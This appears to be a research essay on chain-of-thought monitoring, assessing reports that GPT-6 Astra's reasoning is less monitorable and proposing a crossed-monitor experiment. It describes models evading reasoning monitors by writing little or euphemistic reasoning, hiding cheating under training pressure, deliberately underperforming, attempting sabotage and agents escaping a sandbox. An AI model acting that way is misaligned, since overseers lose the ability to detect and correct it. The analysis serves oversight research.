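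Changing the model while keeping the monitor the same can also provide evidence. In a 2025 stress test, the detection rate for the same kind of monitor fell to about 10% on one model but stayed at 86% to 88% on its successor, which suggests a difference between the models.

### The findings reread

| Finding | Monitor used | Separating checks | What we may conclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 acknowledges 39% of hints | A judge based on Claude Sonnet | Young later tried three methods on different transcripts | One judge accepted 39%. The rest did not necessarily hide the hint |
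| Twelve models acknowledge 70% to 83% of hints (Young) | Pattern search, pipeline and Claude Sonnet 4 | Same transcripts for all three; no clean runs or human labels | At least a quarter of the disagreement between the pipeline and Sonnet has a cause other than strictness |
| A penalised model hides its cheating (Baker and colleagues) | The monitor that set the penalty | None in the result as usually cited | Training can defeat the monitor it uses |
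| Coding models evade a monitor (Anwar and colleagues) | Qwen2.5-7B, also used in training | New models trained against a Llama monitor | Models can learn to evade either monitor, but perhaps not both with the same text |
| Monitoring fails in mathematics and Lean without a penalty (Anwar and colleagues) | Qwen2.5-7B, not used in training | Legibility and coverage ratings; samples read by the researchers | The text is readable but often gives a small monitor no sign of the hack. In Lean, the size of the fall is uncertain |
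| Writing models exceed the word limit unnoticed (Yan and Hewitt) | Two monitors, neither used in training | Stronger monitor, retraining, reading test | Much of the evidence was probably in the text, and the monitors missed it |
| Judging models favour Gemini unnoticed (Yan and Hewitt) | The same two | The same three | The text often shows the scores but rarely the reason for them |
| Coding models write faulty programs unnoticed (Yan and Hewitt) | The same two | The same three, plus several random seeds | Some training runs leave almost no reasoning to read, while others leave checkable drafts |
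| Conflicting rewards reduce monitorability | Monitors for backdoors and for coin flips | Conflicting rewards compared with harmless ones | The type of reward affects the text. Other readers might still follow it |
| Detection is about 10% on one model and 86% to 88% on its successor | The same kind for both models | Model changed, monitor kept the same | The difference points to the models |

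## The reported fall in monitorability of GPT-6 Astra

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it reported that the model's reasoning was substantially less monitorable than that of earlier models, including its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published the same day, describes Astra as "less likely to include incriminating information in its CoT". This claim is about the readable share r, but much of the evidence for it is a monitor's scores, which also depend on the catch rate c.

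The system card distinguishes two kinds of test. In tests under ordinary conditions, OpenAI does nothing to change what the model reveals. In adversarial tests, it tells the model to evade a monitor, or at least mentions that one is present. The overview cautions that its findings come largely from adversarial tests. This caution applies to the finding that Astra can evade monitors, but the lower scores under ordinary conditions are a separate result.

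### Three views of the same runs

In the ordinary tests, OpenAI shows the monitor the task and either the chain of thought alone, the actions and outputs alone, or everything. The scores are g-mean², averaged across evaluations.

Astra scored lower than GPT-5.6 Sol at most lengths of text, both when the monitor saw only the reasoning and when it saw everything. Astra scored higher when the monitor saw only the actions.

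The difference between the full-view and actions-only scores measures how much the reasoning helps the monitor. This difference is smaller for Astra because the full-view score fell and the actions-only score rose. If the monitor were too weak for Astra in every respect, it should also have done worse when it saw only Astra's actions. The problem therefore seems to come from the reasoning text or from how well the monitor reads it.

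Only part of the rise in the actions-only score is real, which weakens that inference. On health questions that test the influence of a patient's opinion, Astra's final answers cite the opinion more often. But in ShadeArena, where models carry out a hidden second task, Astra scored better because it hid confidential figures less skilfully. In two other environments, OpenAI attributes the higher scores to the monitor's mistakes on GPT-5.6 Sol's runs. It says the monitor made these mistakes partly because Sol's long chains of thought confused it, which is puzzling because the actions-only monitor wasn't supposed to see them.

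### What OpenAI discloses about the comparison

| Question | Answer in the system card |
|---|---|
| Which model was the monitor? | GPT-5.6 Sol, at a reasoning effort between "high" and "x-high" |
| Was it the same for both models? | Apparently, since OpenAI names only one for these tests |
| How were thresholds set? | Not stated |
| Did OpenAI try stronger monitors? | None reported for these tests |
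| Did people read the transcripts? | OpenAI reviewed some by hand, but reports no blind reading |
| How was reasoning length matched? | Scores are plotted against length, with one point for each reasoning effort. Some comparisons leave out empty chains of thought, but the matching procedure isn't stated |
| How many true cases were there? | Only minimum requirements are stated |

The first answer matters most because the monitor, GPT-5.6 Sol, is one of the two models being compared. It read its own reasoning in one half of the comparison and the reasoning of Astra, a newer and more capable model, in the other. Any advantage it has in reading its own text would make Astra look worse, and so would any difficulty in following a stronger model. Using the same monitor for both models doesn't remove either problem.

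The scores also can't be compared directly with those in *Monitoring Monitorability*, the paper that introduced the evaluations, because that paper used GPT-5 Thinking as the monitor. A trend drawn through scores from different monitors would be weak evidence for the claim, made by some commentators, that Astra's monitorability fell too steeply for rising capability alone to explain.

### Different causes in different environments

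OpenAI attributes most of the average gap to shorter chains of thought that omit or weaken the evidence. Its comments on individual environments are more varied. This table covers the reasoning-only view.

| Environment | Astra compared with GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI's explanation | Likely source |
|---|---|---|---|
| ShadeArena; health questions with missing evidence | Lower, but the gap largely closes at longer matched lengths | Short or empty reasoning | The text |
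| Destructive actions; health questions with a patient's opinion | Lower even at longer matched lengths | The reasoning gives an independent-looking justification and leaves out the influence | The text |
| Impossible coding tasks | Lower at short matched lengths, slightly higher at long ones | At short lengths, mostly where the monitor draws the line, plus mildly euphemistic wording; at long lengths, false alarms on GPT-5.6 Sol | Mostly the monitor |
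| Confirmation consent (whether the model had approval for an action) | Slightly higher at longer lengths | Few true cases, little overlap in length, and disagreements between monitor and grader | Labels and small samples |

The coding result resembles the earlier example of a drier model whose scores shift while the threshold stays fixed. Astra tends to describe its workaround as ordinary code organisation, while GPT-5.6 Sol says more openly that it is bypassing the limit. GPT-5.6 Sol's honest runs also contain more material that looks suspicious, such as temporary hacks that it later reverses. Setting each model's threshold from its own honest runs would show how much of the reported fall in monitorability is real.

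Labeling errors could also contribute to the coding gap, because a more capable model may find more honest solutions that OpenAI's rule counts as cheating. OpenAI doesn't report an audit of the labels for Astra.

On the patient-opinion questions, the opinion changes Astra's answers on average, but the reasoning often reads as though the model had reached them independently. A stronger monitor might find little more evidence of the opinion's influence in a single chain of thought. The final answer may still reveal that influence, so someone who reads only the reasoning could miss evidence visible to the user.

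### Shorter reasoning

At medium reasoning effort, Astra's chains of thought are substantially shorter than GPT-5.6 Sol's, and notably more of them are empty or nearly empty. These cases are the clearest evidence that r fell, because no reader can find incriminating words in an empty chain of thought.

If the gap disappears at matched lengths, whether it still matters depends on what the comparison is for. In an invented example, each model has 100 true cases. GPT-5.6 Sol always writes usable reasoning, and the monitor catches 80 cases. Astra leaves 40 chains of thought empty, and the monitor catches 80% of the other 60, or 48 cases. Astra's detection rate is 32 points lower, but the rates are equal when empty chains of thought are excluded. A developer can learn from the overall rate how much the monitor will miss at this setting. The comparison without empty chains of thought shows that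 the reasoning Astra does write is as easy to monitor as Sol's.

Matching by length also tends to compare Astra at a high effort setting with GPT-5.6 Sol at a lower one. If Astra's scores recover in this comparison, a developer could regain some monitorability by making the model reason for longer, but this would take more computing power. According to the business magazine Inc. Russia, earlier OpenAI research found a similar tradeoff. A smaller model with long reasoning can sometimes match a stronger model with short reasoning, and it is easier to monitor but needs more computing power.

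The card includes tests by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) that suggest why Astra can write less. Astra had a time horizon of 30.9 minutes on competition mathematics problems when it solved them without written reasoning, compared with 3.6 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol. The time horizon is the length of task at which a model succeeds half the time. AISI warns that Astra may have seen some of the problems in training, which would inflate its result.

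AISI also examined Astra's raw reasoning and found it generally understandable, but more compressed than GPT-5.6 Sol's and with more phrases of unclear meaning. AISI expected some of those phrases to make sense with the right context. A monitor without that context might therefore miss evidence that a better-informed reader would find. AISI didn't test whether Astra evades monitors and made no claim about its overall monitorability.

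### Control over the reasoning text

OpenAI's other main evidence is CoT controllability, a model's ability to follow instructions about its own chain of thought. The test set, CoT-Control, pairs questions from existing benchmarks with instructions such as to use only lowercase letters or avoid a certain word. The score is the share of chains of thought that comply. A low score is reassuring because it suggests the model would also struggle to hide its reasoning.

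Scores were low when OpenAI introduced the measure in March 2026. In OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good*, no current frontier model scored above 15.4%. The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* reports 0.3% for GPT-5.4 Thinking at a length of 10,000 characters. Longer reasoning is harder to control, so comparisons need to use similar lengths. For chains of thought between 750 and 1,250 tokens, OpenAI gives these figures:

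| Model | Chains of thought that followed the instruction |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Thinking | 1.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 16.1% |
| GPT-6 Sol (a cheaper model released after Astra) | 23.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 60.9% |

AISI also measured an increase in its own test, from 48% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 93% for Astra. In one of OpenAI's examples, Astra had to answer a question while thinking about anything other than the question. It described sunlight on a desk and still gave the right answer.

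A weak monitor can't explain these results, because the test doesn't require anyone to find hidden evidence. The scores measure what Astra can do when instructed, but they don't explain why it left evidence out in the ordinary tests, where it had no such instructions. OpenAI calls the tasks practical proxies.

### When OpenAI told the model to evade monitoring

The adversarial tests contain some of the best comparisons in the card, because OpenAI changed the instructions but kept the model the same. In one test, OpenAI told Astra to attack a decoy system. When the prompt didn't mention monitoring, a monitor that read only the reasoning caught every successful attack. When the prompt mentioned the monitor, the detection rate fell substantially and Astra wrote much less, sometimes nothing. Telling Astra to hide reduced the rate further. A monitor that saw everything still caught every attack.

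The perfect score in the first condition works as a positive control, though probably an easy one, because OpenAI had ordered the attack.

In another test, OpenAI told both models to underperform deliberately and avoid detection. On multiple-choice questions, a specialised monitor reading the reasoning detected fewer than 11% of Astra's cases but nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's. The first layer of OpenAI's production monitoring, which had access to the whole transcript, detected almost none from either model. Its misses on GPT-5.6 Sol must be mainly due to its own weakness, because the specialised monitor had found evidence in that model's reasoning. Astra's reasoning may also have lacked the evidence needed for detection.

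Astra could not hide everything from monitors. When a secret mathematics task required substantial written reasoning, a monitor with the full transcript always detected it. In OpenAI's sabotage tests, a sensitive monitor with access to everything missed almost no sabotage, although OpenAI gives one example that deceived it.

Astra may also suspect a test more often than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, under ordinary conditions. In a simulation of internal coding work, its reasoning showed signs of this suspicion in 9.6% of runs, compared with 2.8% for Sol. If Astra also suspects a monitor, it may write less without being told to. This effect isn't consistent, however, since merely mentioning a monitor made little difference to detection in the underperformance test.

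### Why the model might have changed

Several of the competing explanations address why Astra's text changed, so they are compatible with the view that the fall is due to the model. The most debated explanation is architectural. Understanding AI's *OpenAI’s ironic credibility problem* describes a recent change that lets OpenAI's models do more computation before writing each token, which could reduce what they need to put into words. *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (Constantin, 2026) reports safety researchers' concern that Astra reasons less in visible text, and notes that OpenAI's chief scientist co-wrote the 2025 paper asking developers to report such changes.

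That scientist, Jakub Pachocki, replied that the depth of computation in OpenAI's current models is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. If so, Astra is far from doing all its reasoning out of sight. In the card, OpenAI also says it is quite confident that architecture doesn't explain the rise in controllability. That leaves open whether architecture affects how much Astra can do without writing anything.

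Training is another possible cause. OpenAI is "fairly confident" that it put no significant direct pressure on Astra's chain of thought, but this deserves checking because it had accidentally graded the reasoning of some earlier models. OpenAI concluded that the accidental grading was unlikely to have had substantial effects, and Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* found OpenAI's evidence largely but not completely reassuring. OpenAI also found that Astra's controllability rose during reinforcement learning, whereas its March study had found that such training lowered controllability. It was still investigating the cause when it published the card.

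The falls seem to be concentrated in environments where the reasoning could be used as evidence against the model, which leads some commentators to suspect a motive. That pattern alone can't establish one, because the environments also differ in how much written reasoning they require, how OpenAI labels them and how many true cases they produce.

### Fewer and different cases

Astra misbehaves less often in several of OpenAI's tests. In 54,218 simulated coding tasks, monitors raised 34 flags for more serious misbehaviour by Astra, compared with 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Part of the difference could be due to monitors detecting less of Astra's misbehaviour. In tests with the decoy system, where a program can check what happened, GPT-5.6 Sol attempted an attack in 59.6% of runs when nobody asked for one, and Astra attempted none.

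Rarer misbehaviour also leaves fewer cases to score. In one confirmation-consent comparison, the difference came mostly from two missed cases. The remaining cases may also differ in kind. If better training eliminated the blatant misconduct and left the ambiguous cases, the monitor's detection rate on Astra would fall even if Astra wrote about each kind of case exactly as before. The rate could rise if training removed the subtle cases first. Scoring both models on the same problems would reduce this uncertainty, but OpenAI doesn't state that it did so for these results.

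### Updates from October and November

In late October, OpenAI described a layered monitoring system in *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026). According to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*, the company replayed the recorded activity from the Hugging Face attack through the new system. The system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their sandbox, more than 30 hours before the original breach of Hugging Face. The Astra comparison lacks a test like this, in which the monitor changes but the transcripts stay the same.

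OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), published on 10 November, reports that better pretraining and some architecture changes improve reasoning without a chain of thought, while reinforcement learning and model-generated training data can increase controllability, meaning models' control over their reasoning. The researchers conclude that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more intelligent, but they call both reasoning without a chain of thought and controllability imperfect proxies. Inc. Russia adds that, in separate tests, models with more control over their reasoning were no better at evading monitors. This result weakens the case for treating Astra's controllability score as a measure of its monitorability.

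OpenAI has since released GPT-6.2 Astra. According to its system card, as quoted by the blogger thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the model is better than GPT-6 Astra at evading reasoning monitors in some tests. This result adds to the adversarial findings but doesn't help explain the September scores under ordinary conditions.

### The comparison that would settle it

The most useful experiment would be a crossed design in which at least three monitors, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra and an equally strong model from another developer, read saved chains of thought from both GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra. The transcripts would come from problems on which both models have confirmed true cases. Each monitor would need its own threshold and positive controls for each model, and experts would conduct a blind review of a sample of the cases that every monitor missed.

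Guan and colleagues have released most of the evaluation datasets, but outsiders would also need Astra's raw reasoning to run the experiment. AISI found that even the summaries available through OpenAI's ordinary interface were often missing, in up to 80% of cases on long simulated cyber tasks. OpenAI could run the experiment itself or give the transcripts to an evaluator such as AISI.

Suppose that, at a 5% false positive rate, the original monitor catches 80% of GPT-5.6 Sol's cases and 50% of Astra's, a gap of 30 points. The outside monitor could produce any of these results:

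| GPT-5.6 Sol's cases caught | Astra's cases caught | Gap | Interpretation if the positive controls and expert readings agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 82% | 52% | 30 points | The fall belongs to the model |
| 90% | 85% | 5 points | Most of the fall came from a monitor that couldn't keep up with Astra |
| 70% | 50% | 20 points | About 10 points came from GPT-5.6 Sol's advantage in reading its own text |

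With 200 independent true cases per model, the 95% interval around a 30-point gap would be about 9 points either way. That is precise enough to distinguish the first result from the second, but distinguishing the first from the third would probably take more cases. The investigator should run the comparison once at the same reasoning effort and once on non-empty chains of thought of similar length. If the gap with the outside monitor were 30 points at the same reasoning effort but almost zero at similar length, the fall would be due to the model, specifically to how little Astra writes.
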